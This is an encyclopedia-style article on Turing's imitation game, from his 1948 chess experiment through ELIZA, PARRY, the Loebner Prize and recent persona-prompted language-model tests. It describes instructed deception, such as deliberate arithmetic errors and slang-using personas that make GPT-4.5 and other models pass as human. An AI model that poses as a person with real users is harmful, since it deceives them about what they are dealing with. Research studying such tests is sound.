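# Turing Tests for Language Models in Groups and Games: The Imitation Game and Its Variants

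## Turing's imitation game, 1948 to 1952

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, tests whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. A judge exchanges written messages with hidden correspondents and then decides which of them, if any, is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, proposed the game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. For most of its history, the game has been a private chat between one judge and one or two correspondents. Researchers have since extended it to group chats, where programs join several people, and to party games such as Mafia and Werewolf, where some players hide a role and the rest try to find them by talking.

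Turing described the game several times between 1948 and 1952 and changed the rules between versions. Much of the later argument about who has passed the test, and what passing requires, stems from those changes.

### The chess experiment

The earliest version of the imitation game, which involved no conversation, appears in "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing a computer. *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, reprints the report. Near the end, Turing remarks that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may well call it intelligent when another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, would feel little temptation to do so. Turing then offers "a little experiment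 on these lines".

The experiment needs three men and a "paper machine", Turing's name for a set of written rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper to get the effect of a computer. Two of the men, A and C, are rather poor chess players. The third, B, works the paper machine, whose rules produce "a not very bad game of chess". The players sit in two rooms with some arrangement for passing moves, and C plays against either A or the machine. Turing thought C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He said he had done a less ideal form of the experiment, but gave no results.

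Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, treats this as the prototype of the later test, and the two are closely alike. C cannot see the opponent and has only the moves to go on. C also has to be a weak player because an expert would spot the machine too easily, which is the same reason Turing later excluded computer experts as judges. Proudfoot (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test*, describes C as playing both A and the machine, but in Turing's own wording C plays only one of them and does not know which.

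In 1950 Turing replaced chess with conversation, although his 1948 report had set language learning aside. The report called it the most impressive field for a thinking machine, because it is the most human one, but probably too dependent on sense organs and the power to move about. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, traces the change to disputes in 1949 with two colleagues at the University of Manchester. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, held that chess proved little, because a machine can play it automatically once people specify the rules. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, said in a public lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson's influence is easy to document, since Turing quoted the lecture in 1950 and answered it with an invented dialogue in which an examiner questions a machine about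 its own sonnet. Turing's copy of the lecture also survives, with pencil marks beside the demand for a sonnet. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is weaker, because the remark about chess comes from a book he published nine years after the two men debated the matter.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaces it with a game. He said that answering the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would turn it into something like an opinion poll.

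The game starts with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing supposed that her best strategy was to tell the truth. She can write that she is the woman and that the interrogator should not listen to the other player, but this does not help, because the man can write the same.

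The players communicate by typewriter, ideally over a teleprinter (a machine that sends typed text down a wire), so that tone of voice doesn't give a player away. In Turing's first sample question, the interrogator asks X for the length of his or her hair. X is the man, and he replies that his hair is "shingled", a woman's short cut of the period, with the longest strands about nine inches long.

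Turing then asked, "What will happen when a machine takes the part of A in this game?" He also asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. These two questions replace "Can machines think?"

Typing hides the players' voices and also draws what Turing called a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine can take part without artificial skin. He called the two hidden players "witnesses". They may claim whatever they like about their charms or strength, and the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. The interrogator may ask about any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for a sum, and then for a move in a chess endgame, which the witness finds after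 fifteen seconds.

Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose the game because it is so unlike a human being. A man who tried to pass for a computer would likewise fail at once, because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, yet nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing conceded much of this objection and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Copeland and Proudfoot both infer that he offered success as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, and therefore not as a definition. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether success is even sufficient.

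### The criterion and the prediction

Two statements in the 1950 paper have become confused with each other. The first is the criterion, which compares how often interrogators go wrong when a man plays A with how often they go wrong when a machine does, and sets no fixed number. If interrogators misidentify the players in 30 of every 100 man–woman games, a machine does well enough if its games also produce about 30 errors in 100. If men are poor impostors and win only five games in 100, the machine needs only five. The man–woman game is therefore the baseline for judging the machine, which is why Copeland, in *The Essential Turing*, rejects the view of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges that it was a "red herring".

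The second statement is Turing's forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the players correctly in at most 70 per cent of games. The interrogator would therefore be wrong in at least 30 per cent of them. An interrogator who was right 70 per cent of the time would still do much better than chance, which is 50 per cent. Copeland has found commentators who reverse the forecast and report that machines would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

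For this forecast, Turing assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, half of what he estimated the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would need. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate some sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

Many later accounts have nonetheless taken the five minutes and the 70 per cent as the pass mark. Proudfoot lists this as one of three ways of scoring the game now in use. The second measures whether the machine does better than chance at getting the interrogator to take it for the human, and the third uses the man–woman game as the baseline. She also points out that Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many should be played.

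Turing's figure of 30 per cent of interrogators fooled in five minutes was a forecast, not his criterion. He introduced the forecast with "I believe" and called such beliefs conjectures, a few pages after stating the criterion in quite different terms. Using the forecast as a test has some support in the paper, because Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". But that experiment would confirm only his guess about the pace of progress. Whether a machine that fools 30 per cent of interrogators has also met his criterion depends on how well men do at the same game, which hardly anyone has measured.

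### A woman or a human being?

Read literally, the opening pages of the 1950 paper require the machine to imitate a woman. The machine replaces A, the man whose task was to pass for a woman. B is still a woman, and nothing in the passage changes the interrogator's question, so on this reading the interrogator is still trying to find the woman.

The philosopher Judith Genova defended a similar reading in 1994. Traiger, in *Making the right identification in the Turing test* (2000), also rejects the usual idea that the computer must fool someone into taking it for a human, and favours a test built on the opening game. The strongest textual support for this reading is the criterion, which compares the machine's score with the man's. It seems natural that both should therefore be attempting the same thing.

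The evidence that Turing did not intend the machine to imitate a woman comes mostly from later passages. When he restates the question, he has "the part of B being taken by a man". With a man as the honest witness, the interrogator can hardly be looking for a woman, unless, as a few readers have supposed, the man is now pretending too. When Turing discusses telepathy in the 1950 paper, the interrogator is trying to tell a man with telepathic gifts from a digital computer. When he discusses arithmetic, the worry is again that the interrogator will tell the machine from the man. Copeland also cites two radio talks. In 1951 Turing described the aim as finding out whether a computer can "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said the machine had to "pretend to be a man". Copeland concludes that Turing was "rather unlikely" to have intended a woman-imitation test.

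Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, shifted the dispute away from Turing's intentions. She argues that his paper contains two different tests, whether or not he meant it to, and that they can give different results. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, a man and a machine each try to pass for a woman, and the experimenter compares their success. In the Standard Turing Test, the machine tries to pass for a human alongside a human who doesn't have to pretend. She prefers the first because it makes both contestants do something difficult. To answer as a woman would, a man has to notice his habitual reply, suppress it and make up a better one, and Sterrett considers that kind of self-criticism a mark of intelligence. In the standard test, the human only has to chat, and much ordinary chat is habitual.

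Sterrett argues that the test does not need to involve gender. Twenty years later, in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, she proposed the television show *To Tell the Truth* as a model with the same structure. Three contestants claim to be the same person, two of them are impostors, and a panel questions them. In one episode, a panellist asked an impostor posing as a Florida sponge diver to name the most dangerous enemy he met under water. He answered "our carelessness". Pressed for a living creature, he named sharks and barracudas but said that nothing was really dangerous. Sterrett found the answer laughably desperate, yet three of the four panellists voted for him. He knew little about sponge diving but enough about what the panel would accept, and Sterrett wants a test to measure that skill.

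Gonçalves takes the gender element seriously because of Jefferson's 1949 lecture, which attributed much of the peculiarity of human and animal behaviour to sex hormones and joked that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". A game in which a machine has to produce convincingly gendered talk would be a fitting reply to Jefferson. The suggestion is plausible but circumstantial, since Turing never mentioned the tortoise and, as Gonçalves grants, did not answer that challenge directly. Shah and Warwick (2016), in *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, are more critical and complain that those who make gender important do not explain what they mean by it.

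Judging by the texts alone, Turing probably wanted the machine to imitate a human being, because he kept returning to that version when he restated the test, although the reading in which it imitates a woman is more faithful to the page where he first stated the game. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him writing the paper quickly and with enjoyment, as "propaganda" for the idea of intelligent machines, and reading bits of it aloud with a giggle, which may be enough to explain the ambiguity. In practice, the human-being version has prevailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* now introduces the game with a person, a machine and an interrogator, and no man–woman stage. Dropping that stage makes the test simpler to run, but experimenters then need another standard for how often a judge should be wrong.

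### The jury of 1952

Turing gave his last full description of the test in a radio discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on the 14th and again on the 23rd. Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000. The speakers read from a script, which all four had altered before the broadcast. The exact wording is a little uncertain because no recording survives and the typescript that Copeland prints carries a note that nobody had checked it against the broadcast version.

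A jury replaces the single interrogator. Its members, who "should not be expert about machines", put questions to a hidden respondent and receive typewritten answers. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing did not put a figure on this. He did not use the man–woman game. The jurors may ask anything, and they may also make statements, as barristers do, such as accusing the respondent of "only pretending to be a man". Turing declined to define thinking, and suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid begging the question.

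Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the respondent is a man. Turing included men because a jury that knew it would only meet machines could always be right by answering "machine" without thinking.

Including real people among the respondents means jurors can't be certain that each one is a machine, but they may still suspect it. Copeland argues that this makes the 1952 version worse than the 1950 one. Jurors who are determined not to be fooled can call every doubtful respondent a machine, and they will misjudge some humans as a result. An interrogator who questions one human and one machine together can't do this, because calling one of them the machine means calling the other human. Łupkowski prefers the single respondent, arguing that it avoids methodological problems that critics have found in testing two at once.

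Newman said that he would like to be there for the match, but that it would be a long time off if the machine was to stand any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years. This forecast describes a harder feat than his 1950 forecast of fifty years, so the longer estimate does not show that he had lost confidence, though readers sometimes take it that way. In the 1950 forecast, an average interrogator has five minutes and can still answer correctly up to 70 per cent of the time. The later one is for a machine that convinces a good part of a jury with no limit on the questioning.

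### Deception in the rules

In every typed version of the game, the machine has to mislead somebody. Under the 1950 rules, player A's aim is to cause a wrong identification, and a man plays this role before a machine takes it over. Copeland points out that the machine may therefore answer no when asked whether it is a computer.

Turing worked this out most carefully for arithmetic. Critics said that an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, since it would never get one wrong. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get them right, but "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator." Random errors would not work, because people make some kinds of mistake and not others, and he expected that a fault in the machine would lead it to choose an unsuitable mistake. The specimen dialogue contains what looks like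 an example. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, so it could be a joke, a demonstration or a misprint, but forgetting a carry in the hundreds column is the sort of error a person makes. By 1952 he was openly allowing the machine "all sorts of tricks", including waiting before it answers and making spelling mistakes.

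The imitation game consists almost entirely of identity deception, which means leading someone to believe that a machine is a person. This is also instructed deception, meaning that the rules call for it. The man who claims to have nine-inch hair is following the rules, and so is the machine that gets a sum wrong. In Turing's scheme, the people who write the rules and the program choose to deceive.

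### Language models, prompts and the three formats

Turing expected that programmers would have to write such a program line by line, or else build a simple "child machine" and educate it. The machines that now play the game are language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A language model can write an essay or hold a conversation by repeatedly producing a likely next piece and adding it to the text. It starts from a prompt, which usually contains instructions as well as the conversation so far. Turing imagined programmers working out which mistakes the machine should make in a sum, but an experimenter today can write in plain English that the model is to pose as a student who types carelessly and is bad at arithmetic.

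The experiments come in three formats. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing's chess game of 1948, the oral examination he mentioned in 1950 as the game "with the player B omitted", and his jury of 1952 all have this format. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. This is the usual modern form of the 1950 game. A group test, which Turing did not describe, puts several people and one or more machines into a single shared conversation, where the participants judge one another, so the same person may be interrogator and witness at once.

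## How the test became a one-to-one chat, 1966 to 2024

Turing's game of 1950 had a judge and two witnesses, but by the early 2020s many experiments had a judge and only one witness. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call this two-party test a standard version of the game and give two reasons for using it: it is easier to run, and the result does not depend on how human the third player seems. The format also became common partly because the first conversational programs talked with one user at a time, long before anyone held a contest, and because the first contest had to rank several programs at once, which is awkward to do in pairs.

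### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first of these programs, ELIZA, in 1966. In its best-known script, it plays a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for trigger words in the user's message and replies with a phrase attached to one of them, or turns the user's sentence into a question with the pronouns switched. If it can do neither, it gives a stock remark. The role suits such a program because a therapist can answer one question with another and need not show any knowledge of the world.

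Weizenbaum's staff reportedly became engrossed in their exchanges with ELIZA and may have had private conversations with it, according to *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2022). Researchers now call the tendency to credit even a very simple program with human qualities the ELIZA effect. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces it to people's skill at picking out faint patterns, which helps them perceive and learn but also leads them to find patterns in clouds, horoscopes and nonsense. This complicates the imitation game, because a program may score well through skilful imitation or merely because the judges are generous.

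Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, built his program PARRY as a model of paranoia. PARRY classified each sentence the interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. For example, "You belong in a hospital" counted as an attempt at subjugation, and a question about whether the Mafia knew where the patient was counted as a threat. Insults raised a variable called anger, threats raised one called fear, and both raised a third called mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then chose its reply from lists of prepared sentences, based on the topic and the levels of the three variables.

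Colby's group first tested PARRY without telling the judges that a program was involved. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, had eight psychiatrists interview a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype and rate how paranoid each one was, from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. In 41 comparisons, PARRY got the higher final rating 15 times and the patient 20 times, with six ties. The group deliberately avoided Turing's question because, in their experience, judges who know they may be talking to a program stop asking about the illness and try to catch the program. They had also noticed that ordinary judges cannot tell a person who jokes and plays games from a program with a poor grasp of language. In a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974), Colby called his tests only "Turing-like".

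Colby and Hilf came closest to Turing's question in a postal experiment, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972). Eight psychiatrists had each interviewed a patient and the program PARRY. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of these transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a program, and asked which. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them were right. Computer scientists might have done better because they knew more about programs, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although with only 41 replies, the true rate among psychiatrists could lie anywhere between about 36 and 66 per cent.

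These readers had two witnesses to compare, as Turing's interrogator does, but they could not question either of them. The psychiatrists who did the interviews had not asked probing questions either, because they did not know that one of their patients was a program. Colby and Hilf conceded that in an ideal test the judges would do the interviewing, and that PARRY would fail such a test.

PARRY's paranoia also helped. Paranoid people evade questions and change the subject, so when the program misunderstood something, its reply could look like a symptom. But three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage instead. Weizenbaum mocked this approach by announcing a model of an autistic child who never responds, which ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for choosing a character whose oddities excuse the program's mistakes.

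### The Loebner Prize

The first public contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had established its prize. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event with a committee that was led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and included Weizenbaum. The committee advertised in a newspaper for judges and picked ten with no special knowledge of computers.

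Each judge talked to every witness, one terminal at a time. Since the organisers needed a winner as well as verdicts, they had the judges rank all the terminals from least to most human rather than pairing each program with a person. The judges then drew a line in the ranking where they thought the machines stopped and the people began.

The committee believed that no program of the day had any chance in an open conversation, so it added two rules. Each witness, human or machine, would discuss a single topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Shieber, one of the referees, describes how they tried to work out what the second rule meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic is Washington, DC, asking whether the city has any zoos seems acceptable, but asking whether it has many marmosets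 seems odd. Asking whether the Washington zoo has many marmosets also seems acceptable, though one referee thought it strayed from the topic.

On the day, faulty equipment cut the number of human witnesses from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs, but five of the ten judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. The six programs together received eight such verdicts out of a possible 60. Shieber counted three judges who took one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

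Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, which is a manner of talking rather than a subject. His program used ELIZA's methods, and they often misfired. When a judge complained that it was making things difficult, "aren't you?", it turned the complaint into a question ending in "aren't i?" Such a reply could pass for a joke in a whimsical conversation, though it would have been a plain failure in one about burgundy. Shieber saw this as the same finesse PARRY had used and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole. He later asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question over and over, which the rules also forbade.

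The shortage of humans may also have distorted the verdicts. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans, and there were now exactly two. A judge who followed the instructions and mistook Clay for a machine therefore had to call a program human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

Shieber objected more generally that a prize of this kind could not advance research. He contrasted it with the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer founded in 1959, when the underlying science was ready and the task was just out of reach. A team won that prize in 1977. Shieber then imagined a yearly prize for the highest human-powered flight, starting in 1492. Somebody wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing within a year, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee announces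 that the field has made little progress. Epstein had drawn a similar conclusion from the 1991 contest, that there had been little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber also argued that limiting the topic destroyed the point of Turing's test, in which the interrogator may bring up almost any human activity. He wanted experts to award the money to promising research.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which scholars had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. He wasn't worried about weak early winners because he thought their failings would encourage others to enter, and that a guaranteed yearly prize would give entrants time for long-term work. In reply to the point about springs, he argued that an early effort to fly on them might at least have led to better coaches, since Mozart had complained in 1781 that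 riding in the mail coach hurt his backside.

Later events supported Shieber's doubts about the contest's value to research. It last ran in 2019, as Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, and no entrant ever won the prize for passing. The language models that later did well in such tests came from general work on predicting text and drew little from the competition.

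Loebner disliked the limit on topics, and the organisers had dropped it by 1995. Loebner (2003) called the limit a "horrible rule" in the online magazine Salon and asked how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described. One difference was that each judge still questioned only one hidden witness at a time. From 2004 the judges questioned a program and a person together. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* reports that the 2008 contest at the University of Reading used one-to-one chats in the preliminary round and pairs in the final. The best-known contest thus moved towards Turing's three-player game some years before language-model researchers took up the two-party version.

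### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 the University of Reading organised a contest at the Royal Society in London to mark sixty years since Turing's death. A program called Eugene Goostman, a finalist for the Loebner Prize in 2008, convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. The judges compared the program directly with a hidden person, so the dispute that followed was about the pass mark and the character the program played, not the lack of a human witness.

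The organisers had taken their 30 per cent pass mark from Turing's 1950 forecast. Temtsin and colleagues report that Copeland objected that the forecast was not a rule for scoring the game.

Goostman's character was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) recounts critics' argument that its makers chose a young, non-native speaker of English so that judges would forgive bad grammar and gaps in general knowledge. PARRY's persona had also excused its weak answers, more than forty years earlier. Turing's rules do not forbid such a persona, and in 1952 he expressly allowed the machine to use tricks. But the persona makes the result less informative, because the program only had to meet the judges' expectations of a foreign child.

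### Language models in two-party tests

ELIZA, PARRY and their successors relied on phrases and rules that their authors had written. A language model composes its own replies, and a short persona prompt is enough to give it a character. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs used several such models in an online game called "Human or Not?". More than 1.5 million people played it in its first month and held over ten million conversations.

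Each chat lasted two minutes. Players took turns, with a limit of 20 seconds and 100 characters per message, and usually exchanged four or five messages apiece before guessing whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. One bot's prompt described Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker in Rio de Janeiro who makes spelling mistakes and is bad at maths. The designers gave some bots the day's local news and weather, delayed the replies to imitate typing, and had some leave the chat if the player was offensive.

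Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games, 73 per cent when their partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a bot. Jannai and colleagues compare the 68 per cent with Turing's forecast, though they acknowledge that their games lasted two minutes and his forecast assumed five. A bigger problem is that the total depends on how often players faced a bot, which the three percentages imply was in roughly four games out of ten. The separate rates are more useful because they show that players could tell people from bots to some extent, even in two minutes. Players judged 73 per cent of people and 40 per cent of bots to be human. They might have done better if fewer people had pretended to be bots for fun.

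Jones and Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, allowed five minutes per game. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports their first experiment, a public online game. They tried many prompts on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and with the best prompt it passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. The best score out of many attempts may be partly luck, so they tested an adapted version of that prompt in a new experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance.

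For this they recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 100 served as human witnesses. The others were interrogators, and each had a single chat with a human, GPT-4, the older model GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included to check how credulous the interrogators were. They prompted both language models to come across as young, sassy, careless about spelling and not very knowledgeable, and not to try very hard to seem human. The software delayed each message by about as long as a person would take to read, think and type.

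The table shows how often interrogators judged each kind of witness to be human.

| Witness | Public game (2023) | Controlled experiment (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed. Interrogators judged it human 54 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. ELIZA's rate was far lower, at 22 per cent, which suggests that the interrogators were neither guessing at random nor believing everything. Jones and Bergen called this the first robust demonstration of a pass in a two-party test. GPT-4 would have failed a stricter test that required it to match people, because interrogators judged the real humans human significantly more often.

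Temtsin and colleagues noticed that this careless young person strongly resembled Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the persona might explain the pass. The results for GPT-3.5 give this some support. GPT-3.5 did no better than ELIZA in the public game, but with the prompt that Jones and Bergen adapted from their most successful one, it reached 50 per cent, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score. The interrogators also differed, so the prompt may not account for the whole improvement.

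Both models are long out of date, and even when they were current, a five-minute chat made them seem more human than a longer one would have. In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) gave GPT-4 a real person's chat records to imitate and had it talk to somebody else. They showed judges this conversation next to one in which the real person discussed the same topic. After three turns (a turn is one side's messages and the other's reply), judges mistook the real person's conversation for the machine's 51.9 per cent of the time. After ten turns, they did so 38.9 per cent of the time.

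Wu and colleagues also tried 110 turns, and the rate fell to 13.3 per cent. To spare their volunteers, they had GPT-4 write both sides of the first 100 turns, and a person joined only for the last ten. The model may have drifted out of character while working from its own text, which could explain the low rate as much as the conversation's length does. The fall between three and ten turns is better evidence of the effect of length, although these judges, like Colby's psychiatrists, only read transcripts and could not ask questions.

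### Comparison with a person and the proportion of machines

A two-party test removes the direct comparison with a person. In a three-party test, a judge who finds both witnesses convincing still has to choose between them and will look for any remaining difference, whereas a judge with one witness can answer "human" and stop looking. Temtsin and colleagues cite Proudfoot's argument that a second witness also keeps the ELIZA effect in check, because a judge who readily sees a mind behind the words will see one behind both sets of words, which gives the machine no advantage. The drawback of adding a second witness, which Jones and Bergen wanted to avoid, is that the machine's score then depends on its rival. For example, a program paired with Cynthia Clay would easily have passed with any judge who found her knowledge of Shakespeare inhuman.

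The judge in a three-party test also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, whereas a judge with one witness has to guess how common machines are. Jones and Bergen told their interrogators only that they would meet either a human or an AI, which sounds like even odds. Only one of the four equally common kinds of witness was human, but the interrogators answered "human" in nearly half of the games. If they had known the real proportion, they would probably have judged both GPT-4 and the real people to be human less often.

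## The three-party test with language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's three-player game about a year after announcing that GPT-4 had passed the two-party version. They expected direct comparison with a real person to make the test harder and a pass more meaningful. If interrogators cannot tell which of the two witnesses is human, the program is indistinguishable from a person, at least under the conditions of the test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in PNAS in May 2026, reported these results and added a longer version of the experiment.

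### Two chats on a split screen

The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in two side-by-side windows, sending the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human, gave a confidence rating and explained the choice. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, about four from each side.

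First, 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, took part for course credit, and then 158 workers on Prolific took part for pay. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, without learning between rounds whether a guess had been right. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

The experiment included three language models. These were GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it would take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules, recent news and some facts that the human witnesses would know, such as what the Prolific workers were earning. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young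 person who uses slang and knows internet culture. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt.

The fourth machine, the 1960s program ELIZA, served as a control. A score of 50 per cent could mean that a machine imitates people perfectly or that the interrogators are picking at random. If the same interrogators regularly reject ELIZA, they are not picking at random.

The table gives the win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

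| Machine | Students | Online workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a character to play, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73 per cent of games. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right just as often, so the two were not strictly indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves, and answer that two real people would not split the verdicts evenly either, since some people come across as more human than others. They argue that a machine only has to be more convincing than most of its human rivals. They add that the human witnesses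 might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Students and online workers

The students were better judges than the online workers against all six machines. The difference was about 20 percentage points for LLaMa, with or without the persona prompt, and only six for GPT-4.5 with the prompt. The difference matters most for LLaMa with the persona prompt, which clearly beat the human witnesses when online workers judged but won only 49 of its 108 games with students. Jones and Bergen still count that as a pass, because 49 is close enough to half that the students may have been guessing.

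They suggest that the students had more in common with their human witnesses. A student can ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, and another student will know. The plain and persona prompts both listed that term's psychology courses, but no prompt can cover everything people on a campus know. Shared knowledge would help an interrogator recognise the person as well as expose the machine, so this explanation also fits the students' better results against ELIZA.

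Online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, while students more often set logic and mathematics problems. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the question types Jones and Bergen counted, so their choice of questions can explain only part of the difference in accuracy. Age, knowledge of language models and regular chatbot use did not predict accuracy consistently in the two groups either. Common ground remains a plausible explanation, though the experiment did not test it directly. The students may also have paid closer attention.

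### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes gives interrogators little time to detect a good impostor, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. Interrogators could no longer finish early, and the typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

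In 396 games, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 per cent (89 of 150), LLaMa 56 per cent (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17 per cent (16 of 95). Both language models passed again, and Jones and Bergen conclude that their earlier result did not come from time pressure.

The extra time may still have helped the interrogators a little. Among online workers, LLaMa's score fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute games to 56 in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17, though each drop is small enough to be due to chance. LLaMa's overall score in the five-minute games was also 56 per cent, but that figure combined online workers with students. GPT-5 had no five-minute score for comparison, and its result does not show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its large lead. Students, who were the better judges, did not play the longer games, and LLaMa had already scored below 50 per cent with them in the five-minute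 games.

### What the persona prompt contributes

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56. The models, rules and interrogators were the same, so the instructions must account for nearly all of the difference. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either students or online workers. Students could reliably pick out both models when they had the plain prompt, but online workers could not reliably pick out either.

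Jones and Bergen argue against giving the credit for passing to whoever wrote the prompt. Every program, including ELIZA, follows instructions that somebody wrote, they say, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as the prompt instructs without being prompted. But Jones and Bergen concede that the plain prompt's failure matters, because that prompt told the models they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and they still failed to find a way to do it.

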